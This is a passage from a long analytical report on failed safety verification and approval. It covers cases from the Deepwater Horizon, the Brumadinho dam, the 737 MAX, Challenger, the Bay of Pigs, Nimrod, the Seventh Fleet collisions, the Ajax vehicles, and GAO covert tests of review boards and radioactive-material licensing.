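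On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. BP operated the well and Transocean owned the rig. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams for closing the well, sat on the seabed. It included a blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well as a last resort. Federal rules required companies applying for a drilling permit to submit proof that these blades could cut the pipe they were using.

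The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS). According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), MMS staff reviewing an application checked that it was complete, free of errors and in line with the regulations, and that the company had current financial cover for an oil spill. The bureau was an interested party, because it was the MMS under a new name.

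Frank Patton, the MMS drilling engineer in New Orleans who approved BP's application, testified in May 2010 that it contained no information on whether the shear ram could cut the pipe. According to Courthouse News' *It Was Kind of a Black Rain Coming Down on My Boat*, he said he had been unaware of the rule requiring this information and had never looked for it in any application. When an MMS investigator asked whether this was only his practice or the whole agency's, Patton wasn't sure. His approval was therefore not evidence that the shear ram could cut the pipe.

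Later inspections didn't fill the gap. An MMS inspector who visited the rig on 1 April testified that inspectors wrote down test results only when a system failed, so there were no figures to re-examine when a system passed. The agency had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. It had employed 55 in 1985, but the number of producing deepwater wells rose from 65 that year to more than 600 by 2009. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the committee's chairman said the MMS had essentially let the oil industry police itself.

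The missing document probably would not have prevented the disaster on its own. The shear ram did close, either on the night of the blowout or two days later, but the forces in the well had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it partly outside the reach of the blades. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, cites a finding by the US Chemical Safety Board that the makers had not designed the ram to cut buckled or off-centre pipe. It also cites a National Academies study which found that the ram could not necessarily cut every type and size of pipe on a rig. BP might have satisfied the rule with a calculation for straight, centred pipe, and the ram would still have failed to cut the buckled pipe. Even that calculation would have needed checking. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that a study criticised Cameron, the preventer's manufacturer, for relying on calculations that often used lower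 shear forces than the job required.

Transocean based its defence on the same point about adequacy. Bill Ambrose, one of its executives, testified that blowout preventers were not designed to cut off a well that was already flowing, and compared the attempt to snipping a fire hose with scissors. If he was right, regulators and companies had relied on a last resort that was unsuited to one of the worst emergencies it might face.

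Before leaving the well, the crew did run another check that could have prevented the accident. This "negative test" lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement at the bottom holds back oil and gas. The drill pipe showed pressure that should not have been there. The crew attributed it to a "bladder effect", tested again through a different line, saw no flow for 30 minutes and recorded a pass. The bureau's investigators found that the explanation was unfounded and that the cement had already failed. A verification can therefore go wrong even after a correct measurement, if the people reading it discount the result.

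The rig's records were unreliable too. At BP's request, workers had converted one of the preventer's rams into a test ram that could not seal the well from below. The emergency team spent days trying to close it before learning of the change in early May. Transocean had kept the up-to-date drawings on the rig, and they sank with it. Five days before the blowout, BP agreed by email to put off maintenance on two other seals and to accept liability for repairs if both failed. The investigators found that neither those seals nor the maintenance record contributed to the disaster, but they criticised BP for accepting the liability with little or no analysis of the seals' condition.

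### Brumadinho: the pass mark

In January 2019 a tailings dam, a structure that holds back wet mine waste, collapsed at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed about 270 people. Vale had to obtain regular declarations from an outside engineer that the dam was stable. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had signed one in 2018.

Engineers judge a dam's stability by its safety factor, the strength of the material divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1 the dam is about to fail, so engineers require a margin above that. For a sudden loss of strength in the waste, TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor below the margin that experts advising Vale had recommended, and they used a lower threshold to justify their declaration that the dam was stable. A careful reader could have used the analysis in the file to question the declaration, but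 officials who saw only the signed page would have read that the dam was stable.

Brazilian prosecutors allege that the engineers signed the declaration under commercial pressure. They cite internal messages in which TÜV SÜD staff worried about losing work from Vale, and they say Vale had already replaced a consultant who would not certify the dam. TÜV SÜD was an outside body, but it had a strong tie to Vale, which paid it for its work. Experiments on auditors test how much such payment matters. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that its declaration followed Brazilian rules. Vale denies knowing that the dam was about to fail. An expert panel engaged by Vale's lawyers concluded that the waste had suddenly lost its strength and behaved like a liquid, and that the monitoring instruments had given no clear warning. If the panel is right, the people below the dam could not count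 on having time to evacuate, so their main protection was the safety margin in the calculation.

### Boeing 737 MAX: the change after the review

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s in certain manoeuvres. The safety constraint was that no likely failure of the system should endanger the aircraft, and Boeing had to support this with a safety assessment.

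Boeing first assessed a version of the 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, that could move the tail only slightly and acted only at high speed. During flight tests, it extended the function to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA had also delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own authorised staff. The engineers who relied on the original assessment may have judged it correctly, but the system that went into service was different from the one it described.

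Somebody has to decide whether each change to a design is large enough to reopen the assessment. Boeing largely made that decision itself, under delegated authority. It had assumed that pilots would recognise a failure and counter it within seconds, but the crews on both accident flights faced several alarms at once.

Boeing argued that it had followed the FAA's certification process, but in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors it admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The failure his lawyers alleged at Boeing is the same one the inspector general found at the FAA, where only some of the people who needed to know about the change were told.

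Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020 but did not end it, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for another three years. That September, the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had taken this work back in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, but they would not reveal a flaw in the design itself, such as the one in MCAS. The alternation could still produce useful evidence if the FAA compares the defects its own inspectors find with those Boeing's staff find.

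### Whether the managers knew

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger in detail and attributed it to the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, engineers see something the design did not allow for, study it and conclude that it is tolerable. They then judge the next, slightly worse result by that standard. Each step follows the procedures, and the people involved believe they are working safely.

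Nobody had planned for the space shuttle's O-rings to erode. After a ring lost 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight, engineers calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches and showed that one missing 0.095 inches still sealed, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. When a nozzle ring then lost 0.171 inches, they extended the model to cover a ring that never seals. They put this reasoning in writing and presented it openly at reviews, which suggests they did not think they were hiding a gamble. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the Challenger launch, testified that he had a "comfort basis" for flying within past experience.

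The evidence also suggests that managers saw the danger. Mulloy told the commission that the April damage was something "we certainly did not understand", and he imposed a constraint because of it. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Thiokol had summarized its response to an earlier leak as "accept risk". Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which the player lowers his standards a little further after each success. At 95% confidence, twenty-four flights without a catastrophe rule out only failure rates above about 12% per flight, assuming the next flight resembles the earlier ones.

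Vaughan's account is more convincing for the six waivers than for the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's engineers had said explicitly that the cold was outside their experience, so the managers could no longer claim to be applying an accepted standard. When Rogers pressed him, Wear conceded that NASA had no data for such conditions. The managers therefore approved the launch after hearing that the evidence did not cover it, although this doesn't prove that they expected a disaster.

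Neither account explains Patton's case, because he had never heard of the rule he was breaking. The difference matters for prevention. Penalties may deter an approver who knows he is taking a risk, and a checklist might have been enough for Patton. Neither would do much for a group whose standard shifts a little with every result, because its members think they are complying. They need a limit that is set before the data arrive and that only an outsider can relax. Marshall's 1980 letter came close to setting one, but according to a handwritten note on the constraint's record, the project manager could lift the constraint, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly.

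## Inquiries into military plans and equipment

An officer who doubts a military plan may have to raise those doubts with the superiors who want to carry it out. The records are often secret, but the Bay of Pigs invasion is unusually well documented because the US government later published many of the papers in which officials set conditions for the operation and judged whether it could meet them.

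### The Bay of Pigs: the escape route

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. Within three days Castro's forces had killed more than 100 of them and captured nearly 1,200. President John F. Kennedy had inherited the project from Dwight Eisenhower. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the State Department's digest of its documents on Cuba, Eisenhower told Kennedy the day before Kennedy took office that the United States could not allow Castro's government to continue. Kennedy added the conditions that the landing be quiet, that US forces not openly intervene, and that the exiles have a way to survive if they lost the beach.

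The CIA first proposed to land near Trinidad, a small city at the foot of the Escambray mountains. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, judged this the best area in Cuba for the operation. According to intelligence reports, about 660 anti-Castro guerrillas were within 25 miles, and the Chiefs advised leaving them there so that a beaten force could withdraw to them. Nobody had shown that the force could reach them, but the mountains and the guerrillas were close.

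The Chiefs admitted they knew little about the exiles themselves. Their view of the force's fighting ability rested on "second and third hand reports", and their staff had gathered the facts at one briefing on 31 January. They found no sign that anyone had done a standard check of the exiles' combat readiness. The companies due to land by sea had never practised a landing and had none scheduled. Supplies would run short against even moderate resistance. The Chiefs still gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", which The Black Vault's *Chronology of Document Releases Related to the Formulation of U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997) calls "guarded approval". General David Gray, who led the evaluation, later said that by "fair" he meant about three chances in ten. The memorandum gave no number, and a civilian could easily have read "fair" as better than even.

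The Chiefs also recommended that officers from three services inspect the force, and a team visited the training camp in Guatemala. Maxwell Taylor, the retired general who investigated the failure for Kennedy, reported that the team put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15. It warned that without surprise, a single Cuban aircraft with machine guns could sink most of the invasion fleet. The team had checked one of the plan's main assumptions before the decision and found it weak. On the day of the landing, Cuban aircraft destroyed two supply ships, and Taylor named the shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause of defeat.

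On 11 March Kennedy rejected Trinidad as too spectacular and asked for a quieter landing, preferably at night. The CIA returned within days with three alternatives. The Chiefs preferred the one at the Bay of Pigs, in the Zapata swamp, but added that none was as feasible as Trinidad, according to a National Security Archive chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces. They addressed this advice to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, but Taylor found that the senior civilians apparently never learned of the reservation. Because the Chiefs went along with Zapata, Kennedy and others thought they had endorsed it, when they had only preferred it to the other two alternatives.

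The swamp made the beach hard for the Cuban army to reach, but it also trapped the men who landed there. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide who had opposed the invasion, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not fully realised that the Escambray mountains were now 80 miles away, across swamp and jungle. Taylor found that officials had often heard that Zapata was guerrilla country and that the whole force could fight on there if it had to. They therefore thought a sudden disaster very unlikely. CIA officers did discuss a retreat into the swamp, or an evacuation, with the brigade's commander and two of his staff. But most of the men had little or no guerrilla training, and nobody had tried the route. The Chiefs had assessed an escape from Trinidad, and officials assumed the same reassurance applied to Zapata, much as a safety assessment of Boeing's original MCAS stayed in use after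 the design changed.

Kennedy's demand for quiet conflicted with the rest of the plan. The ships could survive only if the exiles' bombers first destroyed Castro's air force, and bombing airfields would attract attention. The bombers struck on 15 April, their cover story soon collapsed, and Kennedy cancelled a second strike due on the morning of the landing. The secret had already been leaking for months. Kirkpatrick (1961), in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*, wrote that deniability was by then a "pathetic illusion", because newspapers had been reporting on the training camps. Anyone reviewing the plan could have checked that constraint by reading those reports.

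Kennedy was responsible for keeping the ban on open intervention, and he largely kept it. But the Chiefs had written in February that, without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The CIA was counting on Cuban volunteers, although the Chiefs said nobody could estimate how many would come. If they didn't come, Kennedy would have to send US troops or let the exiles lose. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA, wrote in notes published after his death that the planners had expected the president to authorise whatever success required once the crisis came, so the agency was assuming he would waive the ban.

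Nobody outside the CIA was responsible for checking the whole plan. According to the CIA's own history of the operation, the departments concerned never formed a joint task force, so the agency ran the project and kept in touch with the other departments.

Participants and historians still disagree about why the invasion failed. Kirkpatrick blamed the agency's planning, staffing and organisation, though he did not examine the purely military phase in detail. The head of the operation replied that Kirkpatrick's account was too negative. Bissell, in *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18*, put more weight on the political restrictions and the loss of air cover. The CIA historian Pfeiffer (1979), in *Official History of the Bay of Pigs Operation*, likewise blamed the failure on the insistence on deniability. The historian Piero Gleijeses argues that the White House and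 the CIA misunderstood each other, since Kennedy believed the force could escape into the mountains and the CIA believed he would rescue it. A second air strike might have kept the ships afloat, but the force would still have been far from the mountains.

### Nimrod: the unread reports

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) had a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find dangers of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

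BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, wrote most of the Nimrod safety case, the MoD's Nimrod project team accepted it, and QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser. The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reprints the review's summary, reports that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These categories may overlap, but at least 40% of the hazards still needed work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives did not disclose how much was unfinished when they presented the work as complete.

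QinetiQ, the independent adviser, should have found the problem, but Haddon-Cave reported that it sent a poorly briefed representative to the acceptance meeting, didn't read BAE's reports and still signed the work off. Someone reading the file would have seen that the adviser had agreed, but couldn't have known that it hadn't read the reports. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, recalls the finding that the MoD wing commander who signed for the safety case had also "failed to check carefully". It compares him with environmental health officers who inspected a butcher before a food-poisoning outbreak and failed to notice that the butcher's hygiene plan claimed meat cooled at a physically impossible speed.

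The project team later dealt with the hazards BAE had left open. It classed one of them, the risk that fuel would reach a very hot air duct near a fuel tank, as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that this duct probably ignited the fire. A duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an account of the review by the safety consultancy Risktec, says that earlier incidents should have been a "wake up call".

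Haddon-Cave attributed the poor work to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. Thirty years is better evidence than the shuttle's 24 flights, but the Nimrod's use changed during that time. The RAF added mid-air refuelling during the 1982 Falklands War, and the review judged that fuel probably escaped during refuelling, so earlier flights without it provided no evidence about that danger.

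The Nimrod case was extreme but apparently not unique. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists faults that Haddon-Cave found in "a significant proportion" of the MoD's safety cases, though he gave no error rate. The faults included great length, obscure language, routine outsourcing to consultants and a failure to concentrate on the major hazards. Long documents can make an approver's job harder because a single serious hazard may be described hundreds of pages in.

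The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 62 of them in full, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The authority opened in April 2010 to regulate military aircraft. Ministers rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which he hoped would make authors look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. He had also presented as a model the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which requires evidence before a submarine may dive. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, an exercise in rationality that can be tedious or rewarding depending on attitude. Attitude probably matters, but a more concrete remedy for QinetiQ's failure was to require the adviser to state what it had read and checked.

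### The Seventh Fleet: the expired certificates

In the summer of 2017 two US destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships. Seven sailors died on the USS Fitzgerald in June and ten on the USS John S. McCain in August. The Navy certifies its crews separately in areas such as seamanship and air warfare, and each certificate expires unless the crew qualifies again.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) testified that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, more than five times the share in May 2015. *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (Navy Times, 2017) reported from the same testimony that more than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. Most were therefore not brief gaps between inspections.

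News reports, such as gCaptain's *Over a third of U.S. Navy ships in Pacific lack training certification*, often turned this into a claim that 37% of the ships had expired certificates. CNN (2017) reported from GAO's figures that a higher share of the ships, eight of 11 or 73%, had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reports that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain six of ten, and that the Navy objected to the findings.

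The Navy knew that the certificates had lapsed. To keep the ships on patrol, it wrote risk plans for individual ships that described how each crew would manage without a current certificate. The local destroyer squadron, the fleet's trainers and commanders in the United States handled these plans. This report classes them as waivers, and they gave the Navy a better record of the lapsed certificates than NASA had of the O-ring constraint. But they became common enough to alarm senior officers who looked into readiness after the collisions, and the admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet began supervising them himself.

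A commander who approves one plan may be making a sensible exception, but if several commanders do the same, most of the fleet can end up uncertified without anyone deciding that it should be. The Navy's own review later in 2017 found that risks had built up gradually, until people no longer recognised that their system for judging readiness had stopped working. This resembles Vaughan's account of the O-rings, except that the Navy's drift involved paperwork rather than test results.

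Superiors had also made the constraint hard to meet. In 2015 GAO found that the schedules of the Japan-based ships contained no dedicated training periods. Crews trained at sea or in whatever time they had between operations. The Navy had doubled the number of ships based overseas since 2006, and gCaptain reported that some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week. The Navy planned to add training time but had not done so by September 2017. A ship's captain could not have fixed this by being stricter, because the choice between fewer patrols and lapsed certificates belonged to admirals and politicians.

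It is less certain how much the lapses contributed to the deaths. The Navy's investigators blamed errors made on the bridge, including confusion on the McCain over which console controlled the steering. Better-trained crews might have avoided these errors, but neither an expired nor a current certificate proves how competent a crew is. Even if both ships were among CNN's eight, that would be weak evidence about the cause, because two ships picked at random from the 11 would both come from that group 51% of the time.

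### Ajax: the written assurances

A minister asked whether the British Army's Ajax vehicles were safe, and senior officials told him in writing that they were. Soldiers fell ill in the vehicles seventeen days after the declaration that followed.

Ajax is a family of six types of tracked armoured vehicle. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) ordered 589 vehicles from General Dynamics in 2014. The Army temporarily halted trials in 2019–20 after soldiers complained that vibration was damaging their hearing, according to The Week's *Why ‘troubled’ Ajax tanks are making a comeback*. The MoD's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) then examined how officials had handled the complaints and found failings. Those findings led to a wider inquiry, Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023). The MoD has since admitted fault in several soldiers' claims for hearing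 loss, according to *Ajax armoured vehicle personnel suffer hearing loss*, a page by Irwin Mitchell, the law firm that represents them.

The approval at issue was "initial operating capability", which meant the Army could send a squadron of the vehicles on operations. Luke Pollard, the defence minister responsible, told Parliament that the programme had met all the criteria on 23 July 2025. *General Dynamics* (Pollard, 2026) explained that the Army declared the milestone on 15 September. The ministerial declaration did not come until 5 November.

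The day before it, Pollard asked five senior people about the safety risk, including the programme's senior responsible owner, the head of the Army and the National Armaments Director, who oversees procurement. This account comes from a later inquiry by Jonathan Simcock, an engineer and former head of the government's major-projects authority, as reported in Felstead's *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (2026). Pollard received written assurances, including one that the evidence showed Ajax to be "demonstrably safe to operate", according to Army Technology's *Ajax AFV labelled utter shambles as MP asks Pollard*. He then said publicly that the MoD would not give the status to any platform it did not think safe, according to European Security & Defence's *Ajax programme halted again* (2025).

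If the five officials relied on the same reports from below, their signed assurances were no check on what those reports had left out. Pollard might have learned more from the soldiers. Two weeks after he said the problems were fixed, Forces News reported in *Soldiers facing medical discharge over Ajax injuries despite minister's safety claims* that three members of the regiment using Ajax were facing medical discharge because of injuries sustained since the vehicle arrived.

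On 22 November, during an exercise called Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain, about 30 soldiers (33 or 35 in later counts) reported symptoms of noise and vibration exposure. The Week cites accounts of soldiers leaving their Ajax vehicles vomiting or shaking uncontrollably. Pollard halted training with Ajax and, in December, also halted trials. According to Hansard (2025), the soldiers had been in 23 vehicles, all of which went through a 45-point inspection.

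A ministerial review reported in January 2026 that the papers sent to ministers "did not reflect the full breadth of known aggregated safety risk". In particular, they left out vibration injuries and the programme's history. Pollard said people had raised problems that never reached the appropriate level, and that inaccurate information had contributed directly to the November decision. Markson (2026) reported in *‘Angry is an understatement’* that Pollard withdrew the operating status and that the senior responsible owner lost the post.

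Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly of the MoD's procurement agency gave MPs a different explanation, saying that crews had not operated and maintained the vehicles to specification. According to Portal Obronny's *Przyszłość programu Ajax pod znakiem zapytania*, a Polish account of the hearing, she said that track tension changed during long cross-country drives, which affected the vibration. The Army's safety investigators found no single cause, but they pointed to wrong track tension and loose or missing engine-deck bolts, and suspected that cold had contributed. In July, Pollard (2026) reported in *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* that a panel of 51 experts had agreed that Ajax was safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters", but had still made 41 recommendations.

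That condition weakens the November assurance. If the tracks loosen during an ordinary day's driving, a crew can start within the parameters and finish outside them. A trial with freshly adjusted tracks might correctly pass the vehicle but show little about its vibration on day eight of an exercise. To verify the constraint, the Army would have had to measure vibration after long drives, with ordinary crews doing their own maintenance. Officials now want crews to do checks whenever they stop, but tired soldiers may not manage this on a battlefield.

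Simcock's inquiry, published on 30 November 2026, found that the vehicles had many design and build faults and were far short of the quality needed for real operations when ministers declared them ready. If the programme had met every criterion, the criteria were inadequate. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes his judgement that the safety culture was "outdated and immature" and that leaders often disregarded staff concerns. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden those concerns from ministers, and instead cited optimism bias, poor communication and weak assurance.

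Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax*, a Greek news article, says that Simcock found the declaration had gone ahead without the approval of the commander of land forces, who had said that Ajax was not ready. This is hard to reconcile with Felstead's account, in which Pollard asked the commander of the Field Army, among others, before receiving false reassurance. If the Greek article is right, an explicit refusal was lost somewhere between the Army and the minister.

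The MoD accepted Simcock's findings and is keeping Ajax. It has resumed limited training and added £2.2 billion to the budget, mainly for maintenance and support, bringing the total above £8 billion. Simcock wrote that Sheldon had seen many of the same shortcomings three years earlier, under entirely different leaders. Replacing the senior responsible owner is therefore unlikely to be enough. The aviation regulator set up after the Nimrod inquiry could not have helped, because it oversees only aircraft.

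### When commanders accept the risk

Officers can fairly reply that in war they may have to act before they have proof. An enemy may dig in during a month of testing, and a destroyer that stays in port for training leaves a stretch of sea unwatched. In terms of the footbridge calculation, delay may do a commander under attack so much harm that almost no test is worthwhile.

In May 1944, before the Normandy landings, Eisenhower's air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, warned him that the planned American airborne drops would end in slaughter. Nobody could test the prediction without dropping the men. Eisenhower asked for the objection in writing, considered what would happen to the troops on the beach without the airborne divisions, and went ahead. The losses were far lower than Leigh-Mallory had feared. The decision would have been defensible even if Leigh-Mallory had been right, because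 Eisenhower knew the objection and had authority over everything it affected.

Urgency is a better excuse in some of these cases than in others. The CIA believed that Castro would soon have Soviet jets, and the Seventh Fleet had too few ships for its missions. But the Nimrod safety case took four years, and Ajax was about eight years late when it went on a training exercise. The missing checks would often have been quick, too. An aide could have measured the distance from the Bay of Pigs to the mountains on a map, and QinetiQ could have read the reports it was advising on.

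An approver can accept an unverified risk honestly by recording which constraint is unmet or unchecked, what the evidence shows, how bad the harm could be and who is accepting it. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires such a decision before anyone is exposed to the hazard. A programme manager may accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official may accept a high one, and a user representative must formally agree. After Nimrod, British military aviation made named officers, called duty holders, personally answerable for risks to life from the aircraft they operate.

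Kennedy, the Nimrod team and Pollard each approved a risk that someone below them had described wrongly or left out. Kennedy could not have knowingly accepted the risk of Zapata, because he apparently never heard that the Chiefs preferred Trinidad, and he believed the exiles had an escape route when they didn't. The Nimrod team formally tolerated the fire hazard, but relied on an analysis that had not established how serious it was. Pollard believed he was confirming that Ajax was safe, so he never had to decide whether to send soldiers out in vehicles whose vibration might still injure them.

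The Navy recorded its risks, so a record alone is not enough. Each plan covered one ship, and nobody with the power to cancel patrols had to approve the total risk across ships. Expiry dates could have helped if each renewal had gone to a more senior officer. An admiral asked to give the same ship its third approval would have had to find training days for it or take personal responsibility for sending it out again.

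## Covert tests and field experiments on approvers

Investigators who submit something that should fail can see what an approver reads, requests and accepts without checking. Most have made only two or three attempts, far too few to estimate a false-pass rate reliably.

### A surgical device that did not exist

In the United States, most medical research on people needs the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that must find the risks to participants reasonable and as small as possible. Some boards belong to universities, while others are independent companies. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators from GAO, the audit body of the US Congress, tested three of the independent boards. They invented a company, a researcher and a device that surgeons would implant in women to help them heal after an operation. The device matched several of the FDA's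 examples of devices with "significant risk". The investigators assembled the application from material on the internet, left parts of it vague, and forged the researcher's CV and medical licence.

One board approved the study unanimously after asking for a consent form that was easier to read. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The applicants had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board took this to mean that the device needed no further risk assessment. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. The application also mentioned animal studies, but the board never asked to see them.

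The second board did ask for the animal results. The third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. The investigators didn't have the expertise to invent convincing answers, so they withdrew both applications. A member of the third board later said it had voted unanimously to reject the protocol, which he called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

These two boards worked entirely from documents, as did the one that approved the study, but only these two asked for the evidence behind a claim. None of the three questioned the forged CV or licence, so an unqualified researcher with a better-documented device might have won approval from all of them.

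PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* names the approving board as Coast. Representative Henry Waxman, whose committee held the hearing, said Coast had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed in five years, all but one of them unanimously. A board can protect participants by demanding changes before it votes, so its final votes may make it look more lenient than it is. The only change Coast demanded to the fake protocol was to the wording of the consent form. ProPublica reports that Coast afterwards admitted it had trusted in its members' professional credentials, and that it promised to reform its reviews. Coast closed later in 2009.

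The investigators also tested the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They invented a review board with only a mailbox for an address and registered it online. They then named it in an application for an "assurance", a company's declaration that it will follow the rules on human research. A company needs an assurance before it can get federal research money. HHS approved the application. The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but officials said they did not check whether the information was true. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month.

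Officials told Kutz that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because anyone who lied would probably be caught when applying for funding. But the assurance also mattered outside funding. One of the boards that rejected the device said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company more credible. HHS treated registration as a way to collect data, but the investigators could advertise their fake board as "HHS approved". A real company sent that board a protocol, asking it to approve another clinic for a trial that involved invasive surgery.

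### Licences for radioactive material

Hospitals and builders use small radioactive sources in treatment machines and measuring gauges. Regulators worry that a terrorist could collect enough of them for a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. An international scale ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 3 quantity could permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours. A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state to which the NRC has handed over licensing.

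GAO recommended in 2003 that the NRC verify, by inspection or other means, that buyers would use radioactive material as intended. The NRC agreed and issued new guidance in late 2006. In *Nuclear Security*, Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) tested that guidance by having two sham companies send almost identical applications to the NRC and to a state.

The NRC's examiner phoned nine days later with corrections and wanted the company to certify that it would bring its machines back to its office before moving them to a new building site. The company had no office or building sites, but the investigators faxed the certification, and the licence came in the post about four weeks after they applied. The new guidance suggested 12 checks, including searching for the company online and calling the state to confirm that it was registered, but an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip them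 all. Calling the state might not have helped, since GAO had legally incorporated both companies, but Kutz and colleagues argue that even minimal screening would have raised serious doubts.

The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office and storage area before granting a licence, as her state always did. The investigators had neither, so they withdrew their application. The requirement for a visit stopped it, but nobody learned what the examiner would have noticed on site.

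The NRC suspended this type of licensing while it worked out a response, and later required a visit to every unknown applicant. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) tested those visits. Its investigators set up three more companies, rented an empty unit for each and did nothing to make it look like a business. Officials visited all three.

In the first case, officials asked detailed questions about the business and wanted a state business licence that the company could not produce. The next day they reported that they could not verify the safety officer's work history, which the investigators had made up. In the second, officials refused to issue a licence until the company installed a secure storage container and put up safety signs. In the third, the official accepted the company's promises to build the facilities and hire qualified staff later, and handed over the licence at the end of the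 visit.

All three officials saw an empty room, but only the first two treated it as a reason to refuse. The third regulator used a longer and more detailed application than the others, and a recent NRC review had rated its programme satisfactory in every area. One of the regulators that refused had until recently been under "heightened oversight" because of problems with its licensing staff. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the third regulator's detailed form and good rating did not ensure a careful visit.

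The third official's decision was also partly excusable under the rules. According to GAO, officials were supposed to use the visit to gain confidence that the applicant would use the material as stated, and the applicant did not need to have every safeguard in place. For category 3 quantities, regulators had up to a year after licensing to confirm that the safeguards existed. Although a stricter official would have refused the sham company, a genuine company could still receive its licence before anyone had verified its security.

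Each test also exposed a second weak check, by the vendors, who did not have to ask a regulator whether a licence was valid. In 2007 the investigators altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity. Two vendors agreed to sell them machines, and one offered a bulk discount. In the later test, one vendor agreed to sell them a source on the genuine licence and another agreed to sell them one on an altered copy. Together the two sources made up a category 2 quantity.

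The NRC responded to the later test with training. In answers to a letter of August 2016, it said it had written to the 37 states that issue licences about the importance of checks before licensing, and had set up two working groups. In its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the NRC also maintained that its licensing rules remained adequate for the risks.

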